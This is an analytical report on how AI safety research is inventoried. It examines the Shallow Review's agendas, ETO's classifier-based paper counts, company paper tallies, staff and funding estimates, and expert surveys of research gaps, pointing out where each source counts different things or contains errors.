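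The staff estimate is a range of two to 20, or ten to 100 for some agendas. The methods section does not explain how the reviewers arrived at these ranges. They are probably informed guesses, good enough to tell a tiny agenda from a huge one but not to rank two of similar size.

Adding the estimates together would also count some people twice. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the same ten names in the same order under "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability", with the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. The reviewers split and merged many agendas while they worked, so they may have divided one entry in two and copied the names and estimate into both.

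Not all "outputs" are signs of progress. *Great Models Think Alike* is listed as an output in the entry above and as a critique in the entry for "Supervising AIs improving AIs". *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* is listed as both an output and a critique of chain-of-thought monitoring. An agenda could have a long list of outputs because researchers keep finding that it doesn't work.

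The list of outputs in the weak-to-strong entry is also incomplete, even for papers that appear elsewhere in the review. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities* has the agenda's name in its title but appears only under another agenda, on using existing models to align new ones.

Coverage of critiques is even patchier. The reviewers looked for them through citations, links between forum posts and manual searches, but they say that technical critiques are rare and that their coverage is "likely severely lacking". An entry may list no critiques only because nobody has published any.

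### Work that the review leaves out

Arb Research excludes misuse, policy, standards, legislation, strategy, society's resilience to AI, AI rights, secure data centres and automated cybersecurity. It concentrates on papers and blog posts, so it mostly misses code repositories, private documents and conversations in chat groups. It also uses only public information, and says its picture is therefore off by an "unknown factor".

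The reviewers do not apply the exclusions strictly. The review includes an entry on testing whether models could help make biological or chemical weapons, which mostly concerns misuse, and one on safeguards that detect attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Including them is sensible, since the same companies and researchers often work on both misuse and misalignment. But readers can't tell from the review whether few projects address misuse or the reviewers left most of them out.

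Unpublished work is harder to allow for than an excluded topic. The review estimates that more than 100 FTEs work on safeguards such as classifiers and monitors, and it lists six outputs from the year. For sparse coding, the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders, it estimates 50 to 100 FTEs and lists 44 outputs. People who build safeguards are mostly protecting a company's products, so they may have little reason to publish or may not be allowed to. Counting outputs would make sparse coding look about seven times as large as safeguards, although fewer people probably work on it.

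The reviewers admit to a more general bias. They try to include early and hard-to-describe work, but say that "in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems", by which they mean problems people can already write a paper about. This seriously limits the review's use for finding gaps, because the problems nobody yet knows how to study are among the most likely to be neglected, and a review of published papers is badly suited to finding them. The reviewers also warn that if a paper or person is missing, that is not strong evidence against their relevance.

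### Inactive agendas

The review lists three organisations, including Conjecture and Workshop Labs, as active but with no public technical safety output during the year. It puts agendas known to be inactive in a separate "Graveyard", which includes about half of FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory; JEPA, a design for AI systems that learn to predict abstract features of the world; and an agenda on the science of evaluations.

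For most of the agendas that seemed to have gone quiet, the reviewers asked people involved whether the review had missed anything. Asking is a better check than looking for a broken website, and it doesn't take long with so few agendas. The Graveyard would be more useful if it listed why each agenda stopped, because a researcher thinking of reviving one needs to know whether it failed, lost its funding or lost its leader to another job.

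Changes to the taxonomy can also make an agenda disappear. If the reviewers merge a small agenda into a larger one, they drop it from the list of live agendas but have no reason to add it to the Graveyard, and someone comparing two editions could easily conclude that the work had stopped.

### How many agendas address each problem

The review's website also sorts agendas by the problem they might help to solve. The problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, published in August 2023. The table gives the totals from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* and rewords the problems in plainer language. A "pivotal process" is a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

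| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Systems with different goals will all tend to seek power and self-preservation | 8 |
| A contained AI might escape | 8 |
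| An AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair and sane | 4 |
| People may be unable to negotiate over values with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Pivotal processes may require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Pivotal processes may require plans too complex to understand | 0 |

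The totals count how many agendas might help with each problem, in the opinion of reviewers who spent two hours on each agenda. The reviewers assigned up to five problems to an agenda, as their "best guess" about which ones it would affect if it succeeded. An agenda with three researchers counts as much as one with 100. The totals therefore can't show which problems are neglected, or that four times as much work goes into specifying values (24) as into corrigibility (6).

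Some assignments are surprising. Sparse coding, for example, counts towards specifying values, although its stated theory of change is to break a model's activity into parts and so detect deception. Understanding a model's internals might eventually help people give it the right values, but by that standard almost any interpretability work would count.

The corrigibility total has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the entries for emergent misalignment and miscellaneous evaluations, although both cover resistance to shutdown among other topics.

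The review assigns no problem to at least 15 of its roughly 74 agendas. These include the very large effort to improve models by optimising their outputs, AI control (research on getting useful work safely out of models that may be trying to subvert their overseers), and lie and deception detectors. The last two seem to belong under the problem "could fool human supervisors".

The zero in the last row is probably misleading too. The website describes this problem as the risk that plans may be too complex for people "to verify directly". According to the review's entry on extracting hidden knowledge from models, that work could help when a task is "too difficult for humans to verify directly". Research on debate, in which AI systems argue so that a person can judge between them, has a similar purpose. But the reviewers linked both kinds of research to the problem of fooling supervisors instead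 of this one.

The choice of problems also matters, because Dalrymple drew up the list to explain his own plan. The reviewers name him under "Guaranteed-Safe AI", one of the agendas they linked to five problems. The website describes the list as "noncanonical" and as belonging to one view of the field. Problems that Dalrymple left out have no row, including how to test a model that can detect that it is being tested, although the review has an entry on that subject.

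The review's staffing estimates are better evidence that few people work on corrigibility. Each of the two agendas devoted to it has an estimated one to ten FTEs. These figures are also rough guesses, but they measure how many people work on the problem rather than how many agendas might touch on it.

### The invented titles

After publication, a commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported errors in the entry for its work, "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach". The entry linked to three real pieces of AE Studio research but gave them titles that did not exist, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". It also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that did not seem to exist and whose link was an obvious placeholder containing the words "example critique". The commenter concluded that a language model had made up the titles and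 the critique and that nobody had noticed, and could not tell how many other entries had the same problem.

By February 2026, the reviewers had corrected the entry *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. It listed the three real titles, including *Momentum Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models*, and no longer included the invented critique. The reviewers do not seem to have answered the comment directly or explained how the error happened.

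The reviewers did answer another reader, who asked how much AI assistance had gone into the post. They replied that they had written the review entirely themselves, and pointed to the methods section. There they say that they used language models to crawl web pages, extract details such as titles, filter and sort links, and do the final formatting. They say they gave the models one simple task at a time and "closely watched and reviewed" the results.

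The two accounts are compatible, since people could have written all the descriptions while a model filled in the details of the papers. A real link with a false title would be expected if a model failed to read the page and guessed the title. The critique had no page to be read, so it looks more like sample text that a model produced to fill an empty field. Either way, the close watching failed for this entry, and the mistakes are of the same kind that Saeri and colleagues found when models invented mitigations.

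A copy of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* that has the repaired AE Studio entry still has other mistakes. Its entry on synthetic data credits *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* to Said Boulite and others, but elsewhere in the copy the lead author is Nevan Wichers. A paper on unsupervised elicitation also has different lead authors under synthetic data and another agenda. In both cases, the lead author given elsewhere is among the names at the top of the synthetic data entry, so the mistake is probably in that entry's list of outputs.

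Two faulty entries out of about 74 don't make the review unreliable, and most of its links presumably lead where they should. But the errors show that a title or author in the review can look plausible and still be wrong, so entries need checking before they are cited. The data and code are public, so the reviewers or anyone else could run a program that opens each link and compares the title and authors on the page with those in the entry. This would have caught the invented titles before AE Studio did, though it would miss a paper filed under the wrong agenda.

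### Whether the review stays current

The 2025 edition is still the latest. One of the reviewers told a reader that the team was considering making the review "real-time rather than annual", but no real-time version seems to have appeared. If the team keeps to its calendar, a fourth edition would cover the year to 30 November 2026.

The reviewers have made some additions since publication. The entry on training models to explain their own workings gives its number of outputs as two but lists three, and the entry on how stories about AI influence AI systems gives four but lists five. The extra paper in each was probably a late addition. Such additions are welcome, but they make the review look more current than it is, because a reader who sees one recent paper may assume the reviewers searched for others.

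Arb Research expects that the field will eventually be too large to review by hand at this level of detail, even with language models. The Shallow Review's appendix points to other overviews, including an earlier edition of the Singapore Consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out in July and arranges research by purpose, such as assessing risks, specifying what a system should do and verifying that it does so. It is more recent than the Shallow Review, but it sets out what researchers should work on, so it can't replace a list of what they are doing.

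## Counts of papers, people and money

When there are too many AI safety papers for people to review by hand, a program can count them by searching a large research index for articles that appear to be on the topic. Staff and grants have no comparable index, so people estimate them from websites, grant lists and guesswork. The paper counts range from 80 to about 56,000, mostly because their compilers counted different things.

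### How a program picks out safety papers

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on alignment, bias, explainability, monitoring and robustness (how well a system handles unusual or hostile inputs). It excludes research agendas, most work on privacy or public policy, and AI tools for safety problems in other areas, such as crime prevention.

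ETO deliberately made the definition broad. A paper on racial bias in credit scoring counts as much as one on whether a model would resist shutdown, so the total is the wrong one for someone interested only in existential risk. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that some people in the field had criticised widening the term to cover bias, while others had praised it.

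To train a program to apply the definition, ETO's staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, other CSET researchers separately marked 256 of them, and the two sets of answers agreed 75% of the time. This level of disagreement between people using the same written definition limits how accurate a program trained on their answers can be expected to be.

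The staff then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them checks on keywords, publication venues or dates. They used the rules to roughly label thousands of articles, including many that nobody had read, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on those labels. ETO runs the classifier on English-language AI articles in a corpus of more than 280 million publications on all subjects. The corpus lacks many Chinese journals, and its coverage of the latest two years may be noticeably incomplete.

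ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes a release of the same classifier's labels for OpenAlex, a large open index of research. Others can use these labels for their own counts, but a similar total would not be independent confirmation, since any mistakes in the classifier would affect both counts.

Citation clusters are an alternative to a classifier. A program groups articles that cite one another, and a person picks the groups that look like AI safety. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, a technical paper from CSET, explains that this method can find relevant work that doesn't use the expected words, but the clusters don't match topics neatly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* used this method and found prominent clusters on data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and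 detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. None of these themes is specifically about models deceiving the people who oversee them.

### False positives in a small field

On hand-labelled articles, ETO's classifier had a *precision* of 73.1%, meaning that about a quarter of the articles it selected were not about AI safety. Its *recall* was 79.8%, meaning that it missed about a fifth of the AI safety articles.

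These errors partly cancel out in a total. At those rates, 1,000 selected articles would include 731 real ones, or 79.8% of a true total of 916. The count would be only 9% too high, but a list of the 1,000 articles would be much less accurate, with 269 wrongly included and 185 missing.

But precision depends on how common the subject is, because the more irrelevant articles a program searches, the more chances it has to select one by mistake. ETO took some of its hand-labelled articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so they probably contained a larger share of safety work than AI research as a whole.

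Suppose there are 100,000 AI papers, of which 2,000 are about safety and 32,000 are about computer vision. (ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives computer vision 32% of the total.) One program looks for the safety papers and another for the computer vision papers. Each finds 80% of the papers on its subject and wrongly selects 1% of the rest.

| | AI safety | Computer vision |
|---|---|---|
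| Papers that belong | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Correctly selected (80%) | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| Papers that do not belong | 98,000 | 68,000 |
| Wrongly selected (1%) | 980 | 680 |
| Total reported | 2,580 | 26,280 |
| Precision | 62% | 97% |

The programs are equally good, but the safety count is 29% too high and the computer vision count is 18% too low. Wrongly included papers can make up more than a third of the count for a small subject, even at an error rate that would hardly matter for a large one.

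ETO's figures imply that about 1.25 million AI articles were published between 2017 and 2022, of which its classifier labelled 30,000 as safety research. If the classifier's precision was 73.1% across the whole corpus, the true total was about 27,500. If it wrongly labelled 1% of the other articles as safety research, about 12,000 of the 30,000 were mistakes and the true total was nearer 22,000. ETO says the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that readers should treat the numbers as estimates.

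### Three editions and a falling American share

ETO has published at least three sets of figures, first in *The state of global AI safety research*, then in *Still a drop in the bucket* and most recently in *AI safety*, a page of regularly updated tables. The last total below is calculated from the American figures, 11,829 articles and a 21% share.

| Years | AI safety articles | With American authors | With Chinese authors |
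|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% |

These figures don't establish that the United States lost almost half its share of the field in two years, because they can't all come from the same data. The number of American articles apparently fell from 13,500 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829 when the window moved forward a year, yet the latest tables show annual American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

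The most likely explanation is a change of method. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO replaced its way of matching authors to organisations and countries, which lowered some counts, and dropped a commercial index that had supplied about 7% of its publications. The top ten countries' shares now add up to only about 57%, even though an article with authors in two countries counts for both, so many articles probably have no country on record. America's share of the articles with a known country must be higher than 21%.

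The growth figures are safer to use because each comes from a single edition. ETO found that between 2017 and 2022 the number of AI safety articles grew by 315% and the number of all AI articles by 121%, so safety's share of AI research nearly doubled. ETO's headline finding that safety makes up about 2% of AI research, "a drop in the bucket", is an average for the whole period and does not show this increase.

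China's share is also hard to interpret, in this case because sources differ in how they count papers with authors from more than one country. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China at nearly 36% of all AI publications by 2025, three times its share of safety articles. It uses fractional counting, so a paper with two American authors and one Chinese author might count as two thirds of a paper for the United States and one third for China. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's country data, counts such a paper once for each country.

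The counting rule can't explain the gap, because counting whole papers can only raise a country's share. Some of the gap is real, because Chinese authors are also less common in safety research than in AI research generally within ETO's own data. The rest may come from missing Chinese journals, missing affiliations and the earlier years that ETO covers.

### Papers from the leading AI companies

ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Microsoft (326), IBM (241) and the German engineering firm Bosch (93), but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A broad definition of safety research favours big companies that publish many academic papers. Readers who want to know what the developers of the most capable models are doing need a narrower count.

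*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It covers research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, so most of the bias papers in ETO's total would not qualify.

The forum post *IAPS* summarises a report by the institute of that name, which found 80 technical safety papers from AI companies between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches. The institute's own web page, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, gives 61 papers for the same months. IAPS probably revised the report between the two versions. The larger count is almost a third higher, which shows how much a small count depends on judgements about which papers are relevant.

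Delaney and colleagues identified three areas with little research: multi-agent safety, which concerns interactions between AI systems; "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it; and safety by design, which means building systems to be safe from the start. These findings are now dated. For example, OpenAI staff have since published on emergent misalignment, which researchers study in deliberately flawed models like these.

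Readers commenting on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) questioned both the data and the method. Arthur Conmy checked the subject he knew and assumed from what he found that all the data was "fairly noisy". In another exchange, one reader thought that outsiders might have published more than 90 papers on unlearning alone. Another replied that counting papers was not a good strategy, though total research outside the companies did look competitive with research inside them.

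Counting papers especially understates work that companies keep private, such as the safeguards for which the Shallow Review found few outputs. A company that publishes little may be neglecting safety or keeping its methods private, and an outsider can't tell which from the number of papers.

Delaney and colleagues do not seem to have repeated their count. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke did a similar count of posts on the companies' own websites and found the safety share falling at Anthropic. Finke cautions that a post means something different at each company, that there were few posts, and that where Anthropic publishes may explain some of its apparent decline. Finke suggests counting preprints instead and weighting them by the number of authors, which would at least give a large project more weight than a short note.

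### McAleese's count of people

Counting staff avoids some of these problems because it includes researchers whose work stays private. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had. McAleese found the organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

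The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, has 49 organisations with 500 FTEs. The UK government's AI Security Institute is the largest technical employer, with an estimated 50 FTEs, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do, with 31. Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI has 15.

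The posted tables don't quite match the totals. The last line of the technical table gives 645 FTEs, but its rows add up to 629, including closed organisations. The non-technical table has only 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

McAleese fitted curves to the data and found that the number of technical organisations had grown by 24% a year since 2010 and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. A straight line fitted the data for non-technical organisations well, and McAleese gives a growth rate of about 30% a year. That rate can at best be an average, because a straight line adds the same number each year and its percentage growth therefore keeps falling.

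The curve for technical staff has a more serious weakness. The model uses one staff figure per organisation for every year since its founding. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. This makes the early totals too high, so the estimated growth rate is probably too low.

Comparing the new totals with McAleese's 2022 estimates of 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs overstates growth. The technical field would have doubled in three years and the non-technical field would have grown fivefold, but some of that increase must come from a more complete list. McAleese also notes that the number of researchers tagged "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. Researchers choose their own tags, so part of this rise may be people relabelling work they already did.

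A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the post counts only people at organisations known for AI safety. Many researchers, especially at universities, work on safety without using the label. The reader also said that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that the count was a proxy, suggested adding an "other" category and asked for the names of missing organisations.

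Another reader noticed that Good Ancestors and the Centre for Future Generations were missing and asked about the inclusion criteria. McAleese replied that the lists cover organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contribute significantly to it.

Some errors are overcounts. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. McAleese had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation worked on AI safety, and offered to lower the figure. The first reader expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting. That seems right for technical staff, because correcting the figures for listed organisations cannot add researchers who work elsewhere.

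### What funders give, and what the tallies leave out

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most recent tally of funding, with figures up to 1 November 2026. Manifund runs a website where people post projects for funding, and is itself one of the funders in the bulletin. The table lists the bulletin's seven largest funders by expected giving in 2026 and gives a combined total for the rest.

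| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
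| Six others | $32 million | $93 million |
| Sum | $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

Giving has almost certainly risen a lot in a year, but the table exaggerates the increase by showing it more than tripling, because the two columns measure different things. Coefficient Giving's billion is what it is allocating to catastrophic risks in general. Its $409 million for 2025 is the sum of public grants from two funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million).

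Coefficient itself has said that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, which makes three defensible totals for one funder in one year. Coefficient's public database also omits some large grants, including one of $160 million announced in July 2026. Entries can also change later. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million.

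Most of the other 2026 figures are plans or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a category that includes biological and computer security as well as the safety of models, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. For Longview, the July edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) instead doubled the rise in a running total on its website over the first half of the year, which would give about $350 million.

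The rows also overlap. Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, so some dollars may be counted twice. Manifund says this shouldn't change the overall picture much, which is reasonable because Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 sum.

Funders also support work outside AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used organisations' websites to classify the 89 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. It assigned 86% of about $34 million to AI, or roughly $29 million, compared with $35 million in Manifund's table.

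The table's largest omissions are company budgets and government programmes. It doesn't include what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend on their own safety teams, or the running costs of the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund mentions some other support but doesn't add it to the table, such as computing that the chipmaker NVIDIA values at $250 million over five years, and AI Forge, an American government programme for university research.

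EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page that appears to be machine-written, attempts to estimate all AI safety spending for 2025. It puts spending at $400–700 million for the leading companies, $150–250 million for philanthropic funders, $100–200 million for governments and $50–100 million for universities. The philanthropic range is lower than the public grants from Coefficient's AI fund alone. An error that large in the part outsiders can check is a reason to have little confidence in the company figures.

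### The estimates side by side

| Source | Estimate | What it counts | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | About 56,000 articles, 2019–2024 | Research on alignment, robustness, bias and explainability | Unpublished work and articles only in Chinese |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Three companies' papers on preventing large-scale harm | Other organisations and unpublished work |
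| Arb Research | About 700 links, year to November 2025 | Papers, posts and organisations in technical AI safety | Most work on misuse |
| McAleese | 604 technical FTEs, 2025 | Staff at organisations known for AI safety | Researchers elsewhere |
| Manifund | About $1.85 billion, 2026 | Expected grants from 13 funders | Company and government budgets |

ETO counts four times as many safety articles from Microsoft alone as Delaney and colleagues found at three companies combined. ETO covers more years, but the main reason for the gap is that it includes work on bias and explainability, most of which Delaney and colleagues leave out. Neither figure is wrong, but the ratio between them isn't meaningful.

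ETO's count of papers grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year, while McAleese's count of technical staff grew by 21% a year. The rates differ because the two sources count different things. The number of papers could grow faster than the number of staff if each researcher wrote more of them. It could also do so if people outside the safety organisations took up the subject, because ETO would count their papers but McAleese would not count them as staff.

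The figures for China reflect the same difference in scope. Chinese authors contributed to 12% of ETO's articles, but McAleese's technical list has just one group in China, at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs. ETO would count a Chinese laboratory's robustness research as soon as it was published in English, but McAleese would list the laboratory only after recognising it as an AI safety organisation.

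The two estimates of technical staff seem to define safety work differently. McAleese counts 604 FTEs in the whole technical field, including 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Arb Research counts more than 500 on one agenda alone, improving models by optimising their outputs. Someone who trains a chatbot to give more helpful and less harmful answers counts towards that agenda but is unlikely to appear in McAleese's figures. People in the field disagree about whether this is safety work, and including it or not changes the total by hundreds.

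Dividing the 2025 grants by McAleese's roughly 1,100 people gives more than $500,000 per person. That is too high to be an average cost, particularly since companies and governments pay many of those people themselves. Some grants cover several years, and some pay for computing, courses and events. The grants probably also support many people missing from the staff lists.

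## What experts name as gaps, compared with the inventories

Counts of papers, staff and money show where effort goes, but not whether a subject that gets little effort needs more. That depends on how much the subject matters and what extra work could achieve. Several groups have asked experts which subjects need more work. The experts often prioritise different subjects from those where the inventories show little work, because a subject can get little work without being neglected.

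### Why a category can look empty

An inventory may show little or nothing under a heading for four reasons:

- Nobody works on the problem. Corrigibility comes close, with an estimated one to ten FTEs on each of the Shallow Review's two agendas.
- The work lies outside the compilers' sources. The MIT mitigation database has little on lawsuits and fines, although *When AI Fails, What Works?* found many in news reports.
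- The work has another label. A reader who looks for red teaming among the MIT database's technical measures will miss it, because the team put it under Operational Process.
- Nobody knows a workable mitigation. Many people may want to stop AI from concentrating power in a few companies without having any affordable way to do it.

A gap clearly justifies more funding only if nobody is working on the problem and the problem matters. If the work exists elsewhere or under another label, the remedy is a better search. If nobody knows how to solve the problem, funders can pay for basic research, but they probably won't get a usable safeguard within two years.

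### Testing GRASP's claim about opportunities

Hodes and Corruble write that subjects with hardly any safeguards in the mapping "likely represent opportunities" for policymakers and research funders. But the mapping has only about 80 articles, and they describe it as "not exhaustive".

An incomplete inventory can make risks that have safeguards look like gaps. Suppose a mapping covers 100 risks, of which ten have no safeguard and the other 90 have three each, but the compilers have recorded only half of the safeguards, chosen at random. A risk with three safeguards then has a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of appearing to have none. About 11 of the 90 will appear to have none, along with the ten real gaps, so more than half of the apparent gaps will be false.

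| Share of safeguards written up | Risks that wrongly look empty | Real gaps | Share of apparent gaps that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Fewer than 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 11 | 10 | 47% |
| 20% | 46 | 10 | 18% |

GRASP's coverage is unknown, but with so few articles it is probably well below 90%. Its makers also chose articles by subject rather than at random. Skipping a subject leaves out all its safeguards at once, which makes false gaps more common than in the table.

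"Likely" is therefore too strong. An empty category in GRASP is a good reason to search the MIT database and the research literature, which might take an afternoon, but not a good reason to award a grant. Hodes and Corruble describe the mapping more accurately when they call it a "diagnostic tool".

The OECD article on the project says the mapping highlights market opportunities for startups. But a risk may have no safeguards because nobody would pay for them, in which case a startup would have no customers.

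Matching organisations to risks would have the same weakness. *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests combining MIT's risk repository with a map of safety organisations to see which threats are poorly covered. If the map omitted an organisation, the threats it works on could wrongly appear to be gaps in the field.

### Which research experts would fund

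*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical topics. It was done for IAPS, the think tank that also counted safety papers from AI companies. The team invited 515 people, mainly researchers whose papers it had picked as examples of each topic, and 53 rated at least one topic between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving a topic's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

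The table lists the six highest-scoring topics, then three that respondents thought important but harder to advance. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Testing for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
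| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Testing cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.1 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |
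| Securing the software supply chain | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.7 |
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |

The survey collected 546 assessments, about five per topic, but they were unevenly spread, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 topics for having too few ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked topic, and if one of them had given it 3 instead of 5, it would have come sixth. The result for hidden capabilities is much more robust because 16 people rated it.

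O'Brien and colleagues say their full list of the 15 most promising topics includes only those with an average of at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50.

Asking about importance and tractability separately is the survey's best feature. Unlike an inventory, it helps to distinguish a neglected topic from one on which nobody knows how to make progress. But a low tractability score could also mean that $10 million is too little. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of several security topics and recommend larger, longer programmes, probably with government money.

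Neither question measured how much work was already under way, so a high score doesn't establish a gap. O'Brien and colleagues still conclude that testing for dangerous capabilities is "undercapitalized relative to its importance", though they acknowledge that AI companies, non-profits and government institutes already do it. Apart from the ratings, their main evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work named a lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck. Testing & Auditing is the largest subcategory in the MIT database, so the experts want more of what policy documents already recommend heavily.

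The Singapore Consensus of 2025 sets out research priorities for the whole field, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that it does not rank them. A funder could use it to check whether a proposal belongs to a recognised line of research, but not to choose between two proposals that do.

### Tools that developers could not find

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting about missing tools rather than research topics. Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco in November 2024. Twelve of them had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page briefing. The participants matched harms to technical measures, then listed the open-source tools that existed and those developers still needed.

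Experts named several gaps. Developers had few benchmarks for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound as well as text. AI agents were poorly defended against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads). The communities most affected by AI harms had too few ways to take part in decisions about safety.

People who build systems are well placed to notice a missing tool because they have tried to find it. They also notice problems that a catalogue wouldn't show. François and colleagues report that developers face duplicate tools that often don't work together, yet counting those tools would suggest that they are well supplied.

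In 2023, however, the hosts had coordinated an open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. A group they assembled would probably look hardest for gaps that open-source tools could fill and give less attention to work that needs secrecy, such as protecting a company's model from theft. The list is also becoming outdated. By November 2026 the OECD's catalogue included a tool for testing defences against prompt injection, although the tool's test on a mock agent doesn't show that the gap has closed.

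### Risks that affordable safeguards would leave

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about risks instead of research. Its core team overlaps with the one that built the MIT mitigation database. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

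The experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 risks would be by 2030, each rating only risks within their expertise. They considered a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

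| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

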